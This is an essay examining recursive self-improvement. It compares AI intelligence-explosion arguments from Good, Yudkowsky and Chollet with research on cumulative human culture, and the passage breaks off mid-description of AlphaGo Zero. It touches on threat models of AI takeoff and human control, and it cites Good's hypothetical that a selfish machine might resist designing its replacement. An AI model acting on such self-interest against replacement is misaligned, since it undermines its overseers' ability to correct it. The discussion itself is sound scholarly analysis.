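# Recursive self-improvement in software and in human civilisation

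## What does recursive self-improvement mean, and what is disputed?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system repeatedly improves its own ability to make further improvements. The phrase comes from speculation about artificial intelligence (AI), where it usually describes a program that rewrites its own code or designs a better successor. By 2026 some of the large AI companies were treating it as something they might build within a few years. Some critics think that no software does this, and that only human civilisation does anything like it, by building tools that help people build better tools. Others think that civilisation is a loose analogy at best, and that a program able to redesign itself would be the first real case.

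The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then, for a little more money, one with that of the baby Newton. The next step was to educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning one far faster than any before it, and guessed that it would come in 1978.

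Three years later, Good gave the version of the argument that people still cite, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

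The steps before the last more or less follow from the definition, but the last step, the explosion itself, requires the assumption that each new designer's extra ability outweighs the extra difficulty of the next design. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's "unquestionably" on this ground, arguing that the explosion may not happen if good ideas become harder to find or if the loop depends on some scarce input. J. S. Hall makes a related logical point: if humans can eventually build a mind equal to their own, that mind could build another equal mind, but it doesn't follow that either could improve without limit. Good himself allowed in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it unlikely.

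Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, turned the argument into a proposal for how to build such a machine. Cunningham and colleagues credit him with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" and perhaps with coining it. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) defined a "seed AI" as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He divided any improving process into an improver and a content base, the material it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays roughly the same while the content grows, and pieces of content make further pieces easier to add. One of his examples was human culture, with the brain as the improver. In a strongly self-improving process, additions to the content also make the improver more intelligent.

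An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster, is an example of what he meant to exclude. It applies a fixed set of routines, makes the improvements those routines can find, and stops. It may make many improvements, but none of them improves the compiler's own way of finding improvements.

Yudkowsky was also cautious about the early stages, when he expected human programmers to do almost all the work. He noted that one improvement might lead to a second without the second leading to a third. A seed AI would also need a fair amount of general intelligence before recursive self-improvement became useful, so he did not regard it as a shortcut to building an intelligent machine in the first place.

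### Four meanings

Later writers have used the phrase in at least four senses, and it's easy to shift from a weak one to a strong one without noticing.

In its loosest sense, recursive self-improvement means any positive feedback loop in which a technology contributes to its own improvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gave an example in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report from September 2026 carried by the Los Angeles Times. He said that for years people have used one generation of AI models to write code for the systems that create the next. By this definition, recursive self-improvement has already happened and is not very special. Cunningham and colleagues write that the definition "could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity". François Chollet, an AI researcher who rejects the idea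 of an intelligence explosion, uses the term about this broadly.

Getting better at a task differs from recursive self-improvement, even when the task is part of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that the company runs on each new version of its Claude models. The model receives a program for training a small AI system and has to speed it up as much as possible without making its results wrong. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, and the model being tested changes nothing about itself. The skill could help in making later models, since real training code also needs to run fast, but the test cannot show whether it does or how much it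 helps.

A system gets better at improving when a change improves the process that produces its improvements. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, illustrates this with chess. Chess engines often carry endgame tables, which list the results of positions with few pieces left. Consulting a table is part of playing chess, while building one improves the player. Writing a more efficient program for generating tables improves the process of improving the player, so further improvements take less work.

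A robot that practises grasping and remembers what it learnt gets better at grasping. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, reserves "recursive" for cases where the robot also revises its learning procedure and uses the revised procedure in later learning. To test for this, an experimenter has to separate a better learning procedure from a head start in skill, because a robot that started with more skill could otherwise appear to have improved how it learns.

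Software can change its own code without being recursively self-improving. Yampolskiy (2015) offered early definitions of the term, and Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, set out his scheme as three levels. The lowest level covers programs such as polymorphic viruses, which alter their own code without necessarily performing better. Software at the second level improves its performance within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns, as in automated searches for better neural-network designs. Software at the top level improves its own ability to improve, and Zhang and colleagues think no deployed system has convincingly done this. Some systems are hard to classify, such as the one described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, which revises the code that organises its own work. According to *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving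 AI* (2026), whether such a change counts as recursive depends on how it affects the system's later updates.

The most demanding meaning also requires the system to keep getting better at improving, round after round, without growing help from outside. The example has to be hypothetical, such as a laboratory with constant staff and computing power. Its first model takes twelve months to help produce a better one. The second brings about a comparable advance in nine months, and the third in six. Sunehag calls one such step "recursive gain", meaning that a system helps build a successor that can achieve a similar advance with less work, or a bigger advance from the same resources and information. His criterion for recursive self-improvement is that such gains continue along a sequence of systems.

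Anthropic, by contrast, uses the phrase for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the same phrase to AI merely speeding up AI research, in a report on Anthropic's own research agenda. A system could meet Anthropic's test of autonomy without meeting Sunehag's test of efficiency. For example, a model might build its successor with no human help while every round needed ten times the computing power of the last. The constant laboratory above might meet Sunehag's test but not Anthropic's, because people still work there.

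Because people define the phrase so inconsistently, Cunningham and colleagues centre their analysis on a narrower idea, self-sustaining acceleration, and define it alongside several related terms. Two of the definitions matter most here:

- **Self-sustaining acceleration** occurs when AI systems are sufficient to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or the computing power used for training. The definition allows people to take part. It only rules out explaining the acceleration by a growing supply of them.
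- **An intelligence explosion** occurs when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

In the mathematical sense, an explosion is growth that becomes infinite in a finite time, which is a much stricter condition than the word suggests. Something that doubles every year grows very fast, but it is still finite on any given date. If instead the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within two years. No physical machine could follow that curve to its end, so the definition describes the behaviour of a mathematical model. Good's 1962 standard, growth far faster than any science had seen before, is much weaker, and a process could meet it without exploding in the mathematical sense.

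Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish both of these from "R&D automatability", the point at which AI can make technological improvements that at least match those of human researchers, without human help and at equal cost. Reaching that point would not guarantee acceleration, because research might be getting harder at the same time. Human researchers might also still be working, since firms may be slow to adopt the technology and regulation may delay its use.

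### What counts as the "self"

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" only to mean that the process of improvement refers back to itself, and "auto-improvement" would work just as well. The term doesn't imply that the machine has a self in the philosophical sense. The definition also doesn't specify what improves itself, and people in this debate have at least four candidates in mind: one program, a line of successors, a laboratory, or a whole civilisation.

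In 1962, Good worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. So he saw a real difference between a program that improves itself and one that produces a better successor. He also thought that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several.

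The same difficulty arises with current systems. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a sequence continues) often runs inside a controller, a second program that writes prompts for the model, checks its answers and may have it try again. Sunehag points out that a prompt from the controller counts as a product of the system's own work if the boundary is drawn around both programs, but as outside input if it is drawn around the model alone.

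People can agree on every fact about a case and still disagree about whether anything improved itself, because they may have different units in mind. For example, Claude might write code that Anthropic's engineers review and then use to train the next Claude. If the unit is a single program, there has been no self-improvement, because the Claude that wrote the code is unchanged. If the unit is the line of Claude models, it has contributed to its own improvement, with outside help from the engineers. If the unit is the laboratory, the engineers are part of it, and the outside help consists of things like chips and electricity. If the unit is civilisation, the chip factories and power stations are part of it too, so the condition "without growing outside help" excludes almost nothing.

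A second distinction applies to all four units. *Individual learning ability* is what one mind or model can learn and solve while the tools and knowledge available to it stay the same. *Cognitive technology* is the inherited stock of tools for thinking, such as writing, notation, methods and software. In one of Sunehag's examples, a programmer solves a system of linear equations by calling a function in NumPy, a Python numerical library that relies on routines from an older library called LAPACK, so the programmer doesn't have to write the numerical procedure. Other people's earlier work has made the problem much easier without changing the programmer's ability to learn.

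It's fairly natural to think of a person's brain as the learner and most technology as separate from it. Software has no such obvious division, because a language model's trained weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are stored data, and so are the notes and programs it uses. Someone who thinks mainly of the notes and programs will see self-improvement as the familiar process of building better tools, while someone who thinks of the weights, or of the procedure that sets them, may see a learner that software could one day redesign.

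### Two disputes

One conceptual dispute is whether "recursive self-improvement" describes anything in software beyond people building better tools. A sceptic can say that a model which helps to build its successor is one more tool, and that the surrounding civilisation is improving itself. The opposing view is that a program that changes the mechanism that improves it has done something no hammer or printing press ever did. Measurements of how fast AI is progressing can't settle this, since both views are compatible with any speed.

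The other dispute is empirical and is about whether growth from such a loop, if one exists, would last. A program might improve its own improver for three rounds and then stall. The term would then describe something real in software, but no explosion would follow. An editor's note to Good's 1962 essay raised an early version of this doubt, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make appreciable progress on them. Cunningham and colleagues express the doubt as a measurable condition on how strongly better AI speeds up the search for further improvements.

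Even if the sceptic is right about the concept, the empirical dispute remains open. Sunehag observes that writing, printing and digital networks can speed up progress by letting more people build on shared results, even while each comparable advance takes more work than the last. AI could have the same effect on a larger scale, and progress could accelerate sharply without any program improving itself.

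## How much human ability is individual, and how much is inherited culture?

If writing and printing can speed up progress without making anyone a better learner, much of what people can do may not come from their own minds. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technological artefacts. An accountant with a spreadsheet has more techne than an equally intelligent accountant with an abacus.

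A spreadsheet is a cognitive technology, whereas techne is what an accountant can get done with it. Her techne depends on the tool, on knowing how to use it, and to some extent on her intelligence. Jebari and Lundborg hold that human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while human techne has improved considerably.

They use this distinction to criticise Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* that machines much more intelligent than people pose a major existential risk. They say that human techne varies more between individuals than human intelligence does. So if machines ever surpass human techne, the transition will probably be "prolonged rather than explosive", and human organisations could keep AI under control.

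The reasoning is presumably that if the least and most capable people were close in ability, a steadily improving machine would pass all of them in a short time. If they were far apart, it would overtake some people long before others, and the rest would have time to react.

But the spread of human ability only measures how far the machine has to go, so the inference needs a further premise about how fast machine techne would grow. A machine whose techne doubled every month would cross a wide range quickly, while one that got stuck on a hard problem might take decades to cross a narrow one. Some causes of variation in human techne also don't carry over to software. One person may have less techne than another because she grew up without a school or a computer, whereas anyone with a copy of a program can usually copy its tools and data too.

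The distinction holds despite this objection. But it's harder to say how much of the difference between humans and other animals comes from individual ability and how much from inherited culture, because every adult human has already absorbed a culture. Psychologists have tried to get around this by testing very young children alongside apes.

### Comparing children with apes

Human brains are about three times as large as those of the other great apes. One hypothesis is that the extra tissue makes people better at all kinds of thinking, including remembering, learning and planning. Another, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that humans evolved specific social skills for learning from other people, and that most other distinctively human abilities come from what children learn through those skills.

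These hypotheses predict different results for children too young for schooling, writing or written mathematics to have influenced them much. If human brains are better at everything, these children should outperform apes on every sort of task. If the human advantage is mainly in social learning, they should outperform apes on social tasks and do about as well as apes on the rest.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, dealt with space, quantities and causes. The social tasks dealt with communication, learning from a demonstration, and working out what someone else was looking at or trying to do.

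| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and got about twice as many of the social ones right. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the idea of a uniform human advantage. They also suggested that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills, although nobody could ethically test this.

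The averages were equal, but scores differed on some tasks. The chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to reach a reward, while the children did better on the three tasks that required a judgement about causes before acting. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans might be specialised in understanding unobserved causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. That would be a broader advantage than a talent for learning from others.

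The equal scores also don't show that adult humans without culture would reason about objects no better than adult chimpanzees. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half and still had most of their mental development ahead of them.

The battery may also be too coarse to detect some differences in intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons and found that they performed largely like apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* makes a similar claim about ravens. Perhaps all these animals are about equally intelligent, but if the battery misses differences between a macaque and a chimpanzee, it could also miss one between a chimpanzee and a toddler.

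In cumulative culture, knowledge and technique grow over generations beyond what one individual could invent, so learners have to add to what they copy. Dean, Kendal and colleagues looked for this in children, apes and monkeys, using a three-stage puzzle box, in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012). Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for the apes and monkeys, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

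Eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, 35 children in all, had two and a half hours with the box, and 15 of them reached the third and last stage. Four groups of chimpanzees, 33 animals in all, had 30 hours each. One chimpanzee reached the third stage and four more reached the second. A group of capuchin monkeys had 53 hours, and two reached the second stage but none reached the third. In each of four more groups of chimpanzees, the researchers trained one female to open all three stages and then returned her to her group, but watching her did not help her companions much.

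The children treated the box as a joint activity. Dean and colleagues recorded 23 cases in which one child told another what to do, and 215 in which a child gave away a sticker. They saw no chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily give food to another. Every child who reached the last stage had received instruction or a gift, or had mostly copied what others did. Of the 11 children who had none of this support, seven solved no stage and only one reached the second.

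Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity were directly responsible for the human capacity for cumulative culture, but they had not tested children alone with the puzzle box. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) did so in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, giving each of 35 other children one 20-minute session. Some reached the last stage, so a young child can find the solution without help, though social support may still have helped the original children a great deal.

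How damaging this is depends on the definition of cumulative culture, as Reindl and colleagues point out. Some researchers count any process in which repeated invention and copying improve a technique. Others also require a product that no individual could have invented from scratch, such as a bow and arrow. The puzzle box can illustrate accumulation only in the weaker sense.

National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t* quotes a researcher, Horner, who doesn't think the results rule out cumulative culture in chimpanzees, though she accepts that humans are much better at it. The article also raises the question of whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for candy. The chimpanzees were working for food, which might partly explain why they didn't share.

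### Improving a tool without understanding it

If each generation learns from the last, it might inherit an understanding of how its tools work, or only the tools. If the tools alone are enough, a society could become far more capable than its members without any of them being especially clever.

Researchers have studied this with transmission chains, in which each participant starts from the previous one's results. In a much-discussed example, participants try to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel has four spokes, each carrying a weight that can sit in any of 12 positions. Each chain has five people, who get five attempts each, and everyone after the first sees their predecessor's last two designs and how well they did. At the end, each person predicts which wheel will be faster in each of ten pairs.

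*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of this experiment. In the first, which Derex and colleagues ran in Lille, the wheels got faster along the chains of participants, but the participants didn't get better at predicting which wheels would be fast. The Lille group concluded that a technology can improve without its makers understanding why it works. Some participants also passed on a written theory, but these theories could be inaccurate and could discourage the people who inherited them from exploring other designs.

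Each person tries some variations on an inherited technique, the better ones tend to survive, and the next person starts from those. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, a review of experiments on this process, gives its minimum requirement as "selective copying of successful solutions". If this is right, a group can accumulate know-how that none of its members could explain.

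It's less clear that the participants understood so little. Högberg and colleagues ran their own version in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. They gave participants the prediction test and also marked each person's written theory from 0 to 4 for how well it described the two things that determine the wheel's speed: how far the weights lie from the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass is. The theories improved from the first generation to the fourth, and better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the prediction test were unrelated to the quality of the theories or the speed of the wheels.

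Högberg and colleagues think this shows a flaw in the original design. The participants practised building wheels, but the test asked them to compare pictures of wheels, which is a different skill. That's a reasonable objection to the claim that they understood nothing, but it doesn't show that understanding produced the faster wheels. The faster wheels may have produced the understanding instead. Someone who inherits a fast wheel with its weights near the axle can write down that weights should go there without having worked out much.

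In *Physical Intelligence Does Matter to Cumulative Technological Culture*, Osiurak, de Oliveira and colleagues give understanding a larger role. They also had small groups of people make tools and learn from one another. Physical intelligence, which enables people to understand and improve tools that others have made, was a stronger predictor of how well the tools improved than social intelligence. The learner's physical intelligence mattered even when the learner could talk to a teacher, and the teacher's physical and social intelligence made only a slight difference. The researchers conclude that technological culture needs "great engineers" regardless of its share of "great pedagogues".

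According to Högberg and colleagues, people in the second version of the wheel experiment, in Lyon, came to understand the wheel better by working with it, even when they had received nothing from a predecessor. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports a similar result for basket-making. People who had never made a basket managed to plan and build one, and those who worked alone improved their designs over several attempts. The paper attributes this partly to reasoning about causes, and describes teaching as useful but not essential. Dean and colleagues considered teaching considerably more important.

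I think these results fit together better than the dispute suggests. The wheel has 12 positions on each of four spokes, so there are only 20,736 possible designs, and each attempt gives an immediate and exact measure of success. These are good conditions for trial, error and copying. A boat-builder has vastly more possible designs and may not find out for years that a change was a mistake, so understanding that rules out bad designs in advance is more useful. Neither the wheel experiment nor the basket experiment can establish how much understanding and copying each contributed over human history, but both are evidence against explaining culture by copying alone.

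### Henrich's account of brains and culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich stresses the importance of inherited know-how. One of his examples is manioc, a root that can be poisonous if prepared badly. People in some societies follow a long series of steps to make it safe because their elders did, without knowing what several of the steps are for. Someone who tried to improve the recipe by her own reasoning might leave out a step that seemed pointless and slowly poison her family.

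*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts that people can pass on a technique successfully in this way, but only while conditions stay the same. If the usual materials run out or the environment changes, someone has to adapt the technique, which often requires knowing why it worked.

Henrich's larger claim, in *The Secret of Our Success*, is that culture and brains evolved together. Once our ancestors had accumulated some useful know-how, individuals who were good at picking it up had an advantage. Natural selection therefore favoured larger brains and better social learning. Those brains could acquire and pass on more know-how, which made good learning even more valuable, and so on.

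If this is right, the human brain is partly a product of the culture that earlier humans accumulated, and that culture could accumulate only because brains could absorb it. Individual learning ability and inherited culture are therefore not independent causes of what humans can do. It makes little sense to ask what percentage of human ability comes from each, because taking away either would remove most of the effect of the other.

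Skills for learning from others may also overlap with skills for learning alone. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested the idea that species with more opportunities for social learning should also evolve to be better at solving problems individually. They compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species, using zoo animals so that both had similar surroundings. The Sumatran animals were better at solving problems, more cautious, and better at controlling their impulses. With only two species compared, these differences may have causes unrelated to social life, but the result suggests that the two kinds of learning may not have evolved as separate mechanisms.

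The distinction is also hard to apply within one lifetime. A child who learns to count can solve new problems and learn arithmetic more easily. Numerals begin as cognitive technology outside the child's head, but within a few years they are part of how the child thinks. A psychologist who tests an adult without a pencil or calculator is therefore still measuring a great deal of culture.

The distinction is still useful for explaining changes over short periods. Genes change slowly, so if people can do far more than their ancestors could a few thousand years ago, nearly all of the change must come from culture, even though the ability itself depends on both. The distinction is also useful in experiments, where a researcher can hold the tools fixed and vary the learner, or do the reverse. It does not work for explaining how humans became capable in the first place, over hundreds of thousands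 of years.

Henrich's account also complicates Yudkowsky's description of human culture as only weakly self-improving, which assumes a fixed brain. That assumption is roughly true of recorded history, but if Henrich is right, the growing stock of knowledge changed the brain over evolutionary time. Nobody designed those changes, and natural selection took a great many generations to make them.

### Does culture accumulate in other animals?

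Researchers disagree about whether cumulative culture is unique to humans. If it is, it would be a natural candidate for what sets them apart.

Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees for more than 30 years, thinks that some of their techniques developed cumulatively. Chimpanzees in several places crack nuts with natural hammers, dig for termites, and extract honey from trees and underground nests. The methods differ between communities, and the differences look like additions to a shared repertoire. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* treats this as a serious possibility, but notes that Boesch has to infer the history because nobody saw chimpanzees make the additions.

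Japanese macaques provide a better-documented case. Reindl and colleagues describe a study of a population whose method of washing food became more efficient over 60 years. In the most efficient version, a macaque digs its own pool to rinse potatoes. This counts as cumulative culture if a series of improvements is enough, but it may not if the result has to be something no macaque could invent alone. Nobody has shown that a clever macaque couldn't have thought of the pool without the earlier methods.

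*Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* lists similar claims about crows, baboons, pigeons, bighorn sheep and moose. Some of these animals seem unlikely to have the combination of teaching, imitation and generosity that Dean and colleagues consider necessary. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* raises the possibility that passing behaviour along a chain can produce accumulation without any special cognitive ability. The Lille wheels suggest something similar about humans.

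Chimpanzees may not have accumulated more culture because they are reluctant to give up a method that already works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, researchers taught chimpanzees a laborious way to get a token out of a box and let them practise until it was routine. A high-ranking female then demonstrated a quicker way, but only a small minority switched to it. When the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of those who watched a knowledgeable chimpanzee switched, and the majority could later combine parts of what they had learnt. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) gave 167 American children aged three to five a comparable choice, and most adopted the better method once they had seen it.

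Dean and colleagues had looked for this sort of conservatism and found no evidence of it, since their chimpanzees kept handling the dials and buttons after solving the first stage. Perhaps chimpanzees find it easier to explore further than to abandon a habit. Either way, the chimpanzees in these studies could learn something from others, and it is unclear why that learning led to so little.

A more promising candidate for what sets humans apart is that human culture doesn't seem to run out of improvements. Reindl and colleagues, following earlier work by Mesoudi and Thornton, distinguish changes that approach a fixed best solution from open-ended changes. Pigeons that learn a route from one another get closer to the most efficient route, after which they can't improve it further. Computers have kept improving, and each improvement has opened up uses that nobody was pursuing before. Morgan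 and Feldman argued in 2024 that this open-endedness, rather than accumulation itself, makes human culture distinctive.

If they are right, the experiments on accumulation leave out the most important part. The puzzle box has only three stages. The wheel has a top speed (154 metres an hour in the Lille version), and in all three versions the fourth generation came close to the limit. An optimising compiler stops improving for much the same reason as the pigeons did. So the experiments show something about how improvements begin to build on one another, but very little about why human improvement has continued for so long.

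### What the gap between humans and apes shows

Chimpanzees and humans had a common ancestor around six million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, yet humans have been to the moon while chimpanzees still live in the forest. Writers on AI have used this contrast to argue that machines might also become dramatically more capable after a fairly small change. The argument is attractive because it appeals to something that actually happened.

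Yudkowsky sees the gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence that better brains produce large gains in ability. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as saying that the two species share 95% of their DNA, and that the discontinuity between them "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence. He compares this to a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear. He notes that the rise of human intelligence was a break with the past even without recursive self-improvement, which he treats as a separate and larger reason to expect a sudden takeoff in AI.

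*Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI* (berglund, 2020), a post on the online forum LessWrong, attributes the same gap to a change in how improvement happens. For most of evolutionary history, species became more capable mainly through changes to their genes. Humans then began to pass on knowledge accurately enough for it to build up over generations, which is much faster. On this reading, slightly better brains led to civilisation indirectly, by making it possible to switch from biological to cultural evolution.

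The experiments with apes give some support to each reading. Dean and colleagues found that a trained demonstrator helped chimpanzees very little, so access to a better technique isn't enough without a learner who can use it. Something about human brains had to be different. But the results of Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the difference may have been fairly narrow, and human ability grew enormously over recorded history while brains hardly changed, which makes that growth hard to attribute to better brains.

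I find berglund's reading more convincing as an explanation of human history, though it doesn't exclude a threshold. The final step across it could have been whatever allowed culture to keep accumulating. The two readings differ most in what they imply about intelligence above the human level. If general intelligence keeps bringing large returns as it increases, a mind somewhat better than a human one might leave humans as far behind as humans left chimpanzees. If most of the gap came from the switch to cultural evolution, the same increase in intelligence might bring much less, because humans have already made that switch. We can't tell which to expect from human history, because it is our only case and both brains and culture changed.

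On berglund's account, the analogy can therefore support a forecast about AI only if AI undergoes a comparable change in how it gains abilities. That change could be recursive self-improvement or very fast social and technical coordination among many AI systems. Either might produce a sudden leap, but we can't infer from the history of apes and humans that software is capable of either.

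## Why do some think only civilisation improves itself recursively?

If most of what people can do comes from accumulated culture, it's natural to think that culture is what improves itself and a program is just one of its tools. François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, argued along these lines in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The writer Ted Chiang holds a related view. Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

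Chollet's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence depends on its situation. A brain solves problems only in combination with a body, an environment and a culture.
2. No individual brain has designed one more intelligent than itself, and no individual AI will either.
3. Most human problem-solving ability lies in shared external tools, such as books, computers and mathematics.
4. Civilisation as a whole already uses its tools to build better tools. Its progress is roughly linear, because each improvement exposes a new bottleneck.
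5. So AI will join this process and help it along, but it won't set off an explosion.

Chollet says that manufacturing robots, military empires and personal investments also improve themselves, not just civilisation. But he denies that one AI could improve itself so quickly that it outpaced everything else. Yudkowsky tries to show only that these arguments fail to rule out an intelligence explosion, not that one will happen.

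### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

In an interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, François Chollet objects to treating intelligence as a property of a brain in isolation, like the height of a building. He says that Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have remained a patent clerk. In the essay, Chollet asks whether a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus would survive more than a few days. He also points to children who grew up without human company and never developed normal human abilities.

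Chollet's most abstract argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist.

Yudkowsky replies with an example about predicting flips of a coin that may not be fair. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), where M is the number of heads so far and N is the number of tails. After four heads and no tails, the rule gives tails a chance of one in six. A program that assigned equal probability to every possible sequence would still give tails a chance of one in two after a thousand heads in a row.

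Laplace's rule does no better than that program when averaged over all possible sequences, as the theorem requires. But it does much better with a biased coin and only slightly worse with a fair one. A human is more general still. If the sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads for every flip, while a person notices the pattern and gets nearly every flip right. The real world contains a lot of patterns, so a method can do better on the problems that actually come up without doing better on average across all conceivable ones.

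I think this fully answers the argument from the theorem. The octopus and the isolated children raise a different issue, how much experience a mind needs. Yudkowsky accepts that any learner needs some, but he sees no reason why it must need a lot. If an AI took three days to learn to control an octopus's body, its intelligence would depend on its situation in Chollet's sense, but this would hardly slow it down. As for the children, human babies have nearly always grown up around other people, so evolution didn't select for a brain that could develop without them, but an engineer might still be able to design one.

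Chollet's later work also allows one mind to be more intelligent than another. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise. This is close to what I've been calling individual learning ability. So the premise is true, but it only rules out a machine that becomes arbitrarily capable without any contact with the world, and Yudkowsky says that no major writer on the subject has proposed one.

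### Can one mind do more than a civilisation?

Chollet argues that if brains mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that nobody else could and take over the world. They don't, so he expects a superhuman AI in our world to achieve about as much as a smart person.

Yudkowsky thinks that the range of human ability is a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains have nearly the same design. If a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Natural selection can't easily build a complex ability whose parts rarely occur together, so complex abilities tend to be universal in a species. Einstein's brain was therefore only a slightly better version of the usual one, whereas a machine might be a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster.

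He adds that nobody could have inferred from the cleverest chimpanzee that humans would never reach the moon. This is a good objection to treating the best member of a species as the limit of intelligence, even if culture explains much of the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

Chollet's claim that no brain has designed a better one exposes a gap in Good's argument. Good compared his machine with individual people, but people design AI systems in large groups, using tools and results from thousands of others. A machine could be a much better researcher than any individual and still be unable to replace the field, because that would require outperforming all of those people working together.

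Software might close this gap by running many copies. In a December 2017 blog post, the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but noted that a simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. No member of that population would have to design anything alone.

Yudkowsky replies that a single agent can sometimes beat a large group. His example is Kasparov against the World, a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people who coordinated through an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine inefficiently, presumably because speech carries so little information, and that matching a thousand brains needn't take a thousand times the computing power of one.

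The match is some evidence for that, but it's only one game, and it doesn't compare an individual with a civilisation. Kasparov had learned from generations of recorded games and chess teaching, just as his opponents had. The match shows how badly a crowd can coordinate when it has to agree on a single move, whereas the members of a civilisation mostly work on different problems and pass on what succeeds, often to people they never meet.

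Yudkowsky also observes that the general rule behind Chollet's argument must be false. The rule would be that no single agent can get much further on a problem once civilisation has put a lot of effort into it. Chess computers were already a counterexample, but the best one is a program that had no access to what people had learned about its subject.

### What AlphaGo Zero learned in three days

Go is a board game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. People have played it for thousands of years and built up a large body of recorded games, standard sequences and proverbs. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind developed AlphaGo, a program that learned partly from human games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. The following year DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned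 without any human games.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned:

1. A neural network looks at a position. It gives each possible move a probability and estimates who is likely to win.
2. A search procedure uses the network's output to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations for each move. It usually finds better moves than the network suggests by itself.
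3. The program plays both sides of a game using the search, until one side wins.
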